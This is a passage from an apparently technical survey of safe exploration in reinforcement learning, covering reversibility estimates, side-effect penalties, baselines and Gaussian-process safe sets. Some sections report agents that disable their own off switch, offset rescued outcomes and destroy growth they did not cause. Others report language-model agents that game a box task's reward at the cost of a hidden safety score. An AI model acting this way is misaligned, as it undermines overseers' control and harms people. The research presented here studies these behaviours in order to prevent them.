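φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2,

where φ_π is the probability of return if the agent keeps following π. The factor of one half comes from an agent that shuttles between s and s′ forever. It always returns, so φ_π = 1, but each state comes second half the time, so φ̄_π = ½. If φ̄_π is close to zero, φ_π must be too.

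The bound doesn't work the other way round, so a high φ̄ doesn't prove that an action is safe, although a low one is evidence of danger. Suppose every run starts in a valley, and the only climb to the ridge succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends the run. Once on the ridge, the agent almost never jumps back down. In runs that include both places, the valley nearly always comes first, so the jump from ridge to valley gets a φ̄ close to 1, even though an agent that jumps has only a 10% chance of getting back up.

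The theorem also applies only to the policy that produced the data. To cover all policies, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that π takes every action with probability at least ρ, and prove that φ̄_π is then at least ρᴷ/2 for any action the agent can reverse within K steps. This bound is close to zero when K is large. In the paper's example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, undoing one push takes 17 moves. For an agent that picks one of four moves at random, the bound is about 1 in 34 billion, which is too small for any classifier to measure, so in practice the method can't distinguish actions that are hard to undo from those that can't be undone at all.

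A similar confusion arises when the agent has regular habits. If a cleaning robot always does the kitchen before the hall, the kitchen always comes first in its record. The precedence network will then classify going from the kitchen to the hall as irreversible, although the robot could go back at any time. To limit this error, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent's behaviour changing as it learns and on a training objective that rewards some randomness. The first of these safeguards weakens as the policy settles. The error can keep the agent from taking useful actions, though it isn't dangerous in itself.

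### Penalising a step or refusing it

In the practical version, a network is given two observations from the same trajectory in random order and learns to predict which came first. The trajectory already records the order, so no one has to label the data.

Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward after a step that looks irreversible. The agent may still take such a step if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) screens actions before the agent takes them. A second network estimates φ̄ for each available action, and the agent rejects any proposed action that scores below a threshold and draws another.

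Refusing irreversible actions is sometimes too strict. In Sokoban, a box pushed against a wall is often stuck there permanently, but some targets are next to walls, so the agent has to make some irreversible pushes to win. With the RAE penalty, a standard learning agent improved and consistently solved all 1,000 levels in its training set.

RAE also learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a classic test called Cartpole, without any task reward. It reached the maximum score of 200 because a falling pole looks irreversible. But the penalty needed tuning, because an agent penalized on too many steps could learn to end the episode as soon as possible.

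Grinsztajn and colleagues tested RAC on a version of Cartpole that lasts up to 50,000 steps. They trained its networks on 100,000 trajectories of random behaviour, which lasted 20 steps on average before the pole fell. An agent that chose actions at random, with RAC rejecting the bad ones, kept the pole up seemingly without limit. Two standard learning algorithms reached best scores of 1,152 and 2,801 after 2 million steps of training, about as much data as RAC had. But Cartpole suits the method unusually well, because the whole task is to stay in states from which the agent can recover.

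A third environment, Turf, puts safety and reward in conflict. The agent has to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, and any grass it steps on turns brown permanently, while a stone path is harmless. With a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent spoiled no grass throughout training but learned more slowly. Above 0.4 it never reached the goal, probably because RAC rejected every action that led there. The usable range is narrow because even a freely reversible action scores only about one half. The researchers suggest starting at 0.5 and lowering the threshold until the agent can do its task, so that errors during tuning make it too cautious rather than unsafe.

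The right threshold also depends on how random the environment is. In another test, an agent that moved at random earned a point for each step it survived near a cliff, up to 250, while gusts of wind pushed it towards the edge:

| Chance of a gust | Threshold 0 (no refusals) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 27 | 86 | 239 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 13 | 152 | 250 |

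A threshold of 0.1 gave perfect safety in still air but almost none in strong wind, so tuning the agent only in still air would not reveal the failure.

### Asking a person where it went wrong

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that relies on people to judge whether states are reversible. A person can often see at a glance, for example, that a mug on the floor is out of a robot's reach. A state counts as irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to its usual starting states without help. Once a trajectory reaches an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so a person can find the first one, if there is one, by binary search.

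Suppose a trajectory has 25,000 steps and the mug fell at step 17,000. The person looks at step 12,500 and finds the mug on the table, so the first 12,500 steps are all fine. At step 18,750 it is on the floor, so all later steps are bad. At step 15,625 it is still on the table. Each answer halves the number of steps left to check, and since 2¹⁵ is 32,768, 15 answers are enough to label all 25,000 steps. Earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for each step.

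PAINT uses the labels to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a state is reversible. The agent receives the lowest possible reward, or slightly less, for entering states it can't leave, and it requests a reset when the estimated probability falls below one half. Before the reset, it moves at random for a few hundred steps to collect more examples of states it can't leave.

| Simulated task | Resets | Labels |
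|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | about 750 | 8,748 |

That works out to 12 to 17 labels per reset, which is consistent with binary search. In the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, and fewer as training went on. Xie and colleagues report that earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. PAINT tries to ask for help only when the agent is stuck, whereas Leave No Trace asks whenever its reset policy fails, even if the mug is still within reach and the only problem is a poor policy.

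The comparison isn't entirely even, because PAINT had human labels and the earlier methods did not. In the mug task, its agent also received 1,000 examples of irreversible states before it started. PAINT could probably manage with far fewer labels, though. In a maze task, it needed about 3,260, but fewer than 100 when it queried only states where the classifier was unsure.

One wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half. Xie and colleagues simulated a person who called a stuck state fine 20% of the time. Even when they took a majority vote over ten neighbouring states, the agent solved the maze in only 60% of cases. When the simulated person made the opposite error, calling a fine state stuck, the agent solved it in 80% of cases.

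The classifier can also mistake reversible states for irreversible ones. In the maze, it marked almost everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. The researchers see this as an advantage because it saves pointless exploration, but the agent might never have found a shorter route through one of those places, had there been one. Mistaking an irreversible state for a reversible one is more serious. If the agent gets stuck in a way it hasn't encountered before, the classifier may still label its state reversible, and the agent won't ask for help. In the mug and peg tasks, an automatic reset every 100,000 or 200,000 steps limited how long this could last.

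An agent can also waste a person's time without being stuck. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that people mostly step in when a robot is safe but making no progress, a problem that a test of reversibility can't detect. Their system monitors whether the estimated value of the robot's situation is still rising. If it isn't, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a more promising state stored from an earlier run.

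On five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. Each task had only 20 test attempts, so the improvement in success could be chance. The drop in human control is more convincing because it appeared in all five tasks.

### Rolling back the last step

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates reversibility by checking, after each action, whether the agent returns within K steps to the state it left. A running average of the results gives a score Φ(s, a) for each state and action, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ. The method also includes a rollback, in which the program returns the agent to its previous state if the outcome of a step looks much worse than the agent expected.

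In a gridworld with a cliff, falls decreased from 2.209 to 0.004 per episode. In a simulated taxi, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs decreased from 110.2 to 0.07 per episode. Total reward improved by 55% and 66%, respectively.

These numbers are weak evidence that learning about reversibility helps. When Sorstkins and colleagues tested the parts separately, rollback alone did slightly better than the full method in both environments. The reversibility penalty alone did worse than ordinary learning, by 6.9% on the cliff and 2.0% in the taxi. A likely reason is that an agent making steady progress towards its goal doesn't keep returning to earlier states, so the penalty applies to useful steps as well as dangerous ones.

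The rollback results are also less impressive than they look. The taxi agent needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took. It was still attempting them, and the program was cancelling them. On the cliff, the gain of 220 points is about what removing 2.2 falls at 100 points each would produce, and the agent took no fewer steps to reach its goal.

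Neither environment contains a trap. An agent that falls off the cliff loses points and returns to the start, and one that takes an illegal taxi action just loses points. The paper acknowledges that rollback also requires the ability to restore the previous state on demand. Simulators and some computer systems with saved checkpoints can do this. If every action can be rolled back, no action is irreversible. The method can't undo damage when the previous state can't be restored, as in a car crash.

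### The first irreversible mistake

The Heaven-or-Hell problem applies to these methods too. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. PAINT's agent also has to get stuck before anyone can label where it went wrong.

In the experiments, a mistake only requires a reset, because a person can put the dropped mug back on the table. "Irreversible" here means that the *agent* can't undo the action, so these methods mainly save people the work of resetting. A person can't undo a broken wine glass, but Leave No Trace treats it as no worse than a block pushed out of reach. An agent that has dropped a mug off one side of a table may generalise and avoid the other sides, but it learns nothing about a hazard that looks completely different.

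An agent can learn from recorded mistakes instead of making its own. The agent in Turf spoiled no grass during its own training because Grinsztajn and colleagues had already trained its networks on a random agent's trajectories. Deng and colleagues trained the value function in their real robot's recovery system on recordings of successful and failed attempts.

The recordings have to include failures. Expert demonstrations are especially misleading for methods based on the order of events, because experts tend to do things in the same order every time, which makes every step look irreversible. They are also a problem for training a reset policy, because they contain no examples of states it can't leave. Rare accidents can be missing even from a large and varied set of recordings. If an action causes permanent damage once in 10,000 tries on average, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded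 tries include no accident, and the resulting estimate would be the same as for a perfectly safe action.

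## Why a reversible action can be harmful and an irreversible one harmless

The return rule and the learned estimates of reversibility rest on the same argument:

1. The worst harms are permanent.
2. An agent that can always return avoids permanent harm.
3. So an agent that must always be able to return learns safely.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a good reason to worry about irreversible actions. Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, but the correction helps only if the agent can still do what they now want. A factory robot can no longer do so if it has already broken the expensive machine.

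Even if the worst harms are permanent, a reversible action can cause serious temporary harm. Some harm may also remain after the agent returns to an earlier state, because a state is a description of the world and may leave out things that matter.

### Harm that a way back does not remove

Suppose an agent that controls a building's heating turns it off on a January night and turns it on again in the morning. By noon every valve and temperature is back where it was, but the residents have spent a night in the cold. δ-safety depends only on the probability of return, which was 1 throughout, so the plan is δ-safe for every δ despite the harm to the residents.

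Undoing an action does not always undo its effects on other people. If an agent deletes a public message, people who read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software agents by how far someone can undo them, and they count a restoration as exact only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Undoing an action can also cause new damage. An agent that removes a table it added to a database may leave the database looking exactly as it did before, but erase a row that someone else entered in that table in the meantime.

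The state description can also omit damage. If a rover's state consists of its position and a height map, a rover that crushes a fossil and then drives home has returned to its original state.

### Permanent changes that do no harm

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an omelette, which can't be turned back into eggs, to show that a strict return rule would forbid cooking, however high the reward. The same rule would stop a delivery van from burning fuel and a demolition robot from demolishing anything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban in which coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't complete the task without irreversible actions. Under a strict return rule, an agent would forgo the entire reward in such tasks.

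### How the state description settles the verdict

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which variables make up the state. If the state includes a clock, no action is reversible, not even standing still, because the agent can never return to an earlier time. If it includes the battery level, every move is irreversible unless the robot can recharge. If it omits a vase, breaking the vase counts as fully reversible.

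Random environments cause the same problem even without a clock. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that measures based on reaching particular states become difficult in such environments because almost every state the agent visits is unique.

Designers can ask for a return to any state that is good enough, such as "robot in the dock, vase whole, battery above 20%, at any time of day". This solves the clock problem, but it requires them to list what matters, which a general rule about reversibility was supposed to avoid. An agent that learns from camera images has no explicit list, but it may pick up on the wrong variables, as the arrow-of-time network's response to a clock showed.

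### Replacing the ban with a penalty

A different approach is to let the agent make permanent changes but charge it for them. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is a baseline state to compare the actual state with, d measures how much worse or different the actual state is, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The agent breaks eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty, and walks round a vase if the detour costs less.

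The obvious choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of reaching state y from state x under any policy. (A discounted version also counts the time it takes.) The *unreachability* penalty is then 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 with the first permanent change, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty.

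*Relative reachability* corrects this by counting how many states the agent has lost access to:

d_RR = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. *Attainable utility preservation*, by Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. It takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task, and measures how much the agent's ability to earn each of them has changed. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, with n auxiliary functions,

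d_AU = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could earn from state s. The idea is that an agent which stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably stays able to pursue the one its designers really had in mind.

### Both penalties on one vase

Suppose squares A, V and B lie in a row, with a vase on V. A detour runs from A through C and D to B. The agent starts on A, gets a reward of 50 for reaching B, and loses 1 for each move. Walking through V breaks the vase. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had stood still instead of making its last move.

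The agent can be on four squares while the vase is whole and on five once it is broken, so there are nine states. The agent can reach all nine while the vase is whole but only five after breaking it, so the relative reachability penalty for that move is 4/9, or 0.44. No other move on either route makes any state unreachable.

To calculate the attainable utility penalty, we can use two auxiliary rewards with a discount factor of 0.9. One gives 1 per step while the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 per step while the agent is on B. The move that breaks the vase lowers the value of the first from 10 to 0. It also brings the agent a step closer to B, raising the value of the second from 8.1 to 9. The penalty for this move is (10 + 0.9)/2 = 5.45, and the last step to B adds 0.5.

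| Route | Reward | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase, 2 moves | 48 | 0.44 | 5.95 |
| Round the vase, 3 moves | 47 | 0 | 0.95 |

The agent takes the detour if β is above 2.25 with relative reachability, or between 0.2 and about 49 with attainable utility. Above that range, the attainable utility penalty outweighs the reward even on the detour, and the agent stays on A. If a wall between D and B closes the detour, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is 3/9, and the agent still breaks it for any β below 144. A wide range of β therefore gives sensible behaviour in both cases, which a ban cannot do.

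The result in this example also depends heavily on the auxiliary rewards. Without the reward for an intact vase, the attainable utility penalty is 1.9 on both routes, so no value of β makes the agent prefer the detour. It breaks the vase or, if β is above about 25, doesn't move at all. Turner and colleagues found that about five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions were enough in a small gridworld. Each assigned a random value to every state, so almost any of them would register the loss of a state.

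The original formula also divides the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing, so that the penalty's weight λ has roughly the same effect in different environments. When reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent loses all its auxiliary value, and the penalty reduces the value of a goal worth 1 to 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that value is negative and the agent never finishes.

### Interference and offsetting

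A badly chosen baseline can make a penalty cause the harm it should prevent. The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is also the home state in most return rules. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, many states become unreachable. Agents with either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. Preventing a change that the agent is not responsible for is called *interference*.

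An alternative baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the agent's job is to rescue a vase from a belt that would carry it off the edge. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In a behavior called *offsetting*, the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks.

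Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, used in the vase calculation, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed damage, such as the damage from placing a vase on a moving belt, the program also has to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing.

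| Baseline, with relative reachability | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes |
| Never acted | yes | usually no |
| Skipped the latest action | yes | yes |

The exception in the second row is the version that ignores travel time and counts only losses. Under that version, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty because the agent can always put it back, so the agent has nothing to offset.

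The stepwise baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would cause a crash and spill the coffee anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that some offsetting is desirable. If an agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door.

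One example is a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of the penalty weight corrects this. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the rate of harm relative to a reference action instead of the loss of options. This addresses the problem directly but requires someone to define harm.

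### Results in AI Safety Gridworlds

One environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests for irreversible side effects. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it back. The agent sees only its reward, but a hidden score also subtracts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn high rewards regardless of what happened to the box.

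In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the short route earns a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the safe route earns 43 on both. By taking the safe route, the agent gives up only 2 points of reward and gains 8 points of hidden score.

Krakovna and colleagues found that agents took the safe route with every baseline when penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility, but with none when penalized by unreachability. Even the safe route, which pushes the box sideways, makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

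To get these results, the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best hidden score. This shows that a suitable β exists, but not that designers could find it without the hidden score. The program also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and it tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

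Turner and colleagues compared agents in five gridworlds, including one where the agent could disable its own off switch. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline, put the rescued vase back on the belt. It also failed the off-switch test, because it penalises only lost options and an agent that avoids being switched off gains options. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well, though this can also discourage useful changes. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same two design choices as attainable utility preservation, so the results provide little evidence about whether measuring goals is better than measuring states. A model-free version of attainable utility preservation also failed the off-switch test.

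Newer systems don't avoid the corner by default. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the box task to four language models from 2025 without explaining the rules or the goal. The models' average hidden scores were 6.4 to 9.5 points below their rewards. Leaving the box against a wall or in a corner lowers the hidden score by at most 10 points per episode, so even the model with the smallest gap must have done this in at least 64% of episodes.

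Gallego let two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, revise their own instructions after every three attempts. Their median hidden score was 35 when they saw only the reward, and 43, the best possible, when they also received a warning after each dangerous step. The models learned quickly from these warnings, which came from the hidden score and so gave them outside information about which changes mattered. When 10% of the harmless steps also triggered warnings, Claude's score fell back to 35.

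### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building or removing patterns. Disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a crude penalty, a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state. In levels where nothing moved except the agent, this reduced side effects but also lowered task performance. In a building task, a penalty of 1 reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. A penalty of 2 reduced them to 0.13 and 0.27.

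The penalty did much worse in levels with patterns that changed by themselves. In a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 reduced the share of levels in which the agent found the exit from 64.0% to 6.7%, without reducing side effects. In a removal task with "spawners", cells that keep producing random yellow growth, a penalty of 0.5 increased disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. This is another case of interference, because the agents had an incentive to destroy new growth that wasn't there at the start.

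Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% |
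| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing | about the same | about 75% |

The penalty reduced reward in only one of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that it sometimes helped the agent learn, which could explain the higher rewards. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalised agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects, so the size of the benefit varies between sets of levels. A high enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving. Each run with the penalty also took about 8 hours of computation instead of 6.

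For safe exploration, the training schedule matters more than these averages. In the first task, the agent spent the first 1.1 million of its 5 million steps exploring at random and learning the auxiliary values, with no penalty. The penalty then started at a hundredth of its final weight and increased gradually. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training. The method makes the final policy safer, but it doesn't make every training step safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that rises after each observed failure, which controls the long-run rate of failures but can't prevent the first one.

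### What reversibility stands in for

The link between a way back and safety can be made exact. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that if an agent can certainly get from s to s′ and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, then

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

for *every* reward function with values between 0 and 1. Here V is the most discounted reward the agent can still earn. Reversibility is thus a proxy for keeping the true objective attainable, and it works even if nobody has written that objective down.

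The bound also shows that the proxy weakens as an action takes longer to undo. With γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, an agent can earn at most about 33 in total. An action it can undo in one step changes what it can still earn by at most 1. That limit rises to about 8.8 if undoing the action takes ten steps, and to about 32, nearly the whole total, if it takes a hundred. The return rules with no time limit therefore guarantee little about value, even when the return is certain.

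Two of the counterexamples don't violate the theorem. The heating example stays within the theorem's limit of one step's reward, but a single step can do as much harm as the reward scale allows, which may include injuring someone. The theorem doesn't cover the crushed fossil because the true objective depends on something the state leaves out. Reversibility is a good proxy for harmlessness when an action can be undone in a few steps, no single step can do much harm, and the state includes everything people care about.

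Preferring reversible actions only protects what is already there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues for avoiding side effects because the environment already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. It also treats side effects as a proxy for harm to others, and says there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. This is a good reason to leave things as they are in an ordinary house, but not in a burning one, where an agent that won't break down a door because it can't repair it could let the fire do worse damage.

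## Certifying untried actions as safe from confidence bounds

Requiring that an agent can always get back does not limit the harm it can do on the way, so designers can instead measure the danger itself and limit that. A safety function g(s) gives each state a number, higher for safer states, and the agent may enter only states with g(s) ≥ h, where h is a threshold the designers choose. For a rover, g could be the negative of the slope. The agent doesn't know g in advance and usually has to enter a state to measure g there, but it mustn't enter a state until it knows that the state is safe.

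Generalising from nearby data avoids this problem. If the ground here is almost flat and slopes change gradually, the next square can't be a cliff. The agent needs at least one known safe state to start from and an assumption about how quickly g can change. Both have to come from outside the agent, for the same reasons as in the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

### How far one measurement reaches

The usual assumption is that g is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its values at two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. The agent also keeps a confidence interval for g at each state, running from l(s) to u(s), that contains the true value with high probability. It can certify a new state s if some state s′ that it has already certified satisfies

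l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

The left-hand side is the pessimistic estimate of safety at s. It is the lowest plausible value at s′ minus the most that safety could drop between s′ and s.

On a square grid with L = 0.08 per cell and h = 0, a lower bound of 0.20 at s′ lets the agent certify every cell within 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 cells of s′, which adds 20 cells. If the lower bound is 0.10, the radius is 1.25 and only the four direct neighbours qualify. If it is below 0.08 but not below 0, s′ itself is safe but no new cell qualifies.

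A lower bound can be low because the state is close to the threshold or because the agent has hardly measured it. More measurements can barely raise the lower bound of an interval from 0.10 to 0.12, but just a few may raise it much further if the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50.

The rule certifies everything within a radius, so it can't certify safe ground on the far side of an unsafe strip. Any circle that reached that ground would also include part of the strip. The ground stays uncertified however long the agent explores, and if the best reward is there, the agent never gets it.

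### SafeOpt and one-shot choices

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this rule for problems in which the agent can pick any option at any time, whatever it picked before. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the option x with the highest value f(x) while never picking one whose value is below h. One test used data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. The aim is to find the electrode setting that produces the most muscle activity, and bad settings are often painful.

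SafeOpt gets its confidence intervals from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that encodes how smooth the unknown function is likely to be. After noisy measurements, the Gaussian process gives each option a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near options the agent has tried and large far from them. The interval is μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), where β sets the level of caution. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so an option certified as safe stays certified.

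In each round, SafeOpt chooses from two groups of certified options. Potential maximisers could still be the best option because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Expanders are options for which a result at the top of the interval would let the agent certify a new option. SafeOpt tries the option with the widest interval in either group, and it can stop once all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

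Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never picks an unsafe option and ends within ε of the best option that safe expansion can reach. They don't guarantee finding the best option overall, because no algorithm that keeps to the safety threshold could find it if it lies beyond an unsafe gap.

The expanders matter because reaching a better option can require testing poor ones first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which always takes the certified option with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. Safe-UCB did worse on average because it sometimes left low-value options at the edge of the certified area untested and got stuck at a local optimum.

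In a film-recommendation test, the threshold was the average rating. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, an unconstrained method's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was its first that the user rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above it. SafeOpt still made a few unsafe recommendations across the whole test, which is to be expected because its guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the model suits the data.

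*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applies the method to a flying robot, where each option is a complete set of controller parameters. The robot tries one set at a time, and the next trial doesn't depend on where the last one ended.

### When the agent has to travel

A rover can't jump to any square it has certified. The square may lie behind unsafe ground, or the rover may be unable to leave it again. Turchetta and colleagues therefore added two operators to SafeOpt's rule in their 2016 algorithm, SafeMDP, which assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe:

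- R_reach(X) contains the set X and every state that one action from X can lead to.
- R_ret(S, X) contains X and every state in S from which one action leads into X. Repeating this until nothing more is added gives R̄_ret(S, X), the states from which the agent can get back to X without leaving S.

Let S_t be the states that pass the threshold test at step t. The agent may then enter the states in

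Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R_reach(Ŝ_{t−1}) ∩ R̄_ret(S_t, Ŝ_{t−1}).

Suppose a rover can drop from a rim, A, to a ledge, B, but can only get back up by a ramp through C. Even if B passes the threshold test, the rover has to stay on the rim until C passes too. The safe set therefore limits danger and also requires a safe way back. The return is certain as long as the confidence bounds hold, so there is no need to choose a probability of return, unlike in Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safe condition.

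SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, travels there by the shortest path through certified states, takes a measurement and updates its sets. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stays safe and eventually certifies every state that a safe explorer could certify at accuracy ε.

They tested it in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the researchers set the threshold at 25 to be cautious. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Leaving out parts of the method caused different failures:

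- Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target.
- Without the slope threshold, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually tried an unsafe move.
- Without the preference for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

This evidence comes from one patch of terrain, but the first two failures show why neither a danger limit nor a return rule was enough there.

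The experiment used much narrower intervals than the proof requires. For a guarantee that covers the whole run, the theorem sets

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be, γ_t is the most that t measurements can reveal about it, and δ is the allowed probability of failure (in earlier sections it was the required probability of return). With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first interval already extends about 90 standard deviations in each direction. The experiment used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which aims at safety in each round and not over the whole run. It also certified states directly from the Gaussian process's lower bound at the new state instead of using the distance rule.

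### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

The set Ŝ_t is a pessimistic safe set, because a state belongs to it only if the worst plausible values still leave it safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, pair it with an optimistic safe set, which uses upper bounds and a small allowance ε for measurement noise. The threshold test becomes

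u(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) − ε ≥ h,

and the same checks for reaching and returning follow. The agent may enter the pessimistic set and can ignore everything outside the optimistic one. The states in between are unresolved, and exploration consists of settling them one way or the other.

Measuring only some of the certified states can help expand the certified area. With L = 0.08 and h = 0 again, consider a cell at the edge of that area with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. It certifies none of its neighbours now, but a good result could certify cells up to 2.5 away, so it is worth measuring. A cell with an interval from 0.02 to 0.06 isn't worth measuring for this purpose, because even the best result would leave its neighbours uncertified. A very uncertain cell in the middle of the certified area isn't worth measuring for this purpose either if everything within its reach is already certified.

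SafeOpt and SafeMDP expand the safe area wherever they can, including in directions irrelevant to the task. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this expansion "undirected". GoOSE (2019) directs the expansion by using an ordinary learning algorithm, with no safety rules, to propose a state from the optimistic set. If the state is certified, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE measures certified states relevant to the proposal until it can either certify the proposed state or rule it out. If it rules the state out, the learning algorithm proposes another.

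GoOSE also applies the expansion rule repeatedly to the same data. In a chain of m states where each lower bound is high enough to certify the next state, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one.

SNO-MDP uses the two sets to decide when the agent has learned enough about safety. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, designed it for problems where the agent knows neither the safety function nor the rewards. The algorithm first expands the certified area, then searches for the best policy inside it, with an exploration bonus for uncertain rewards.

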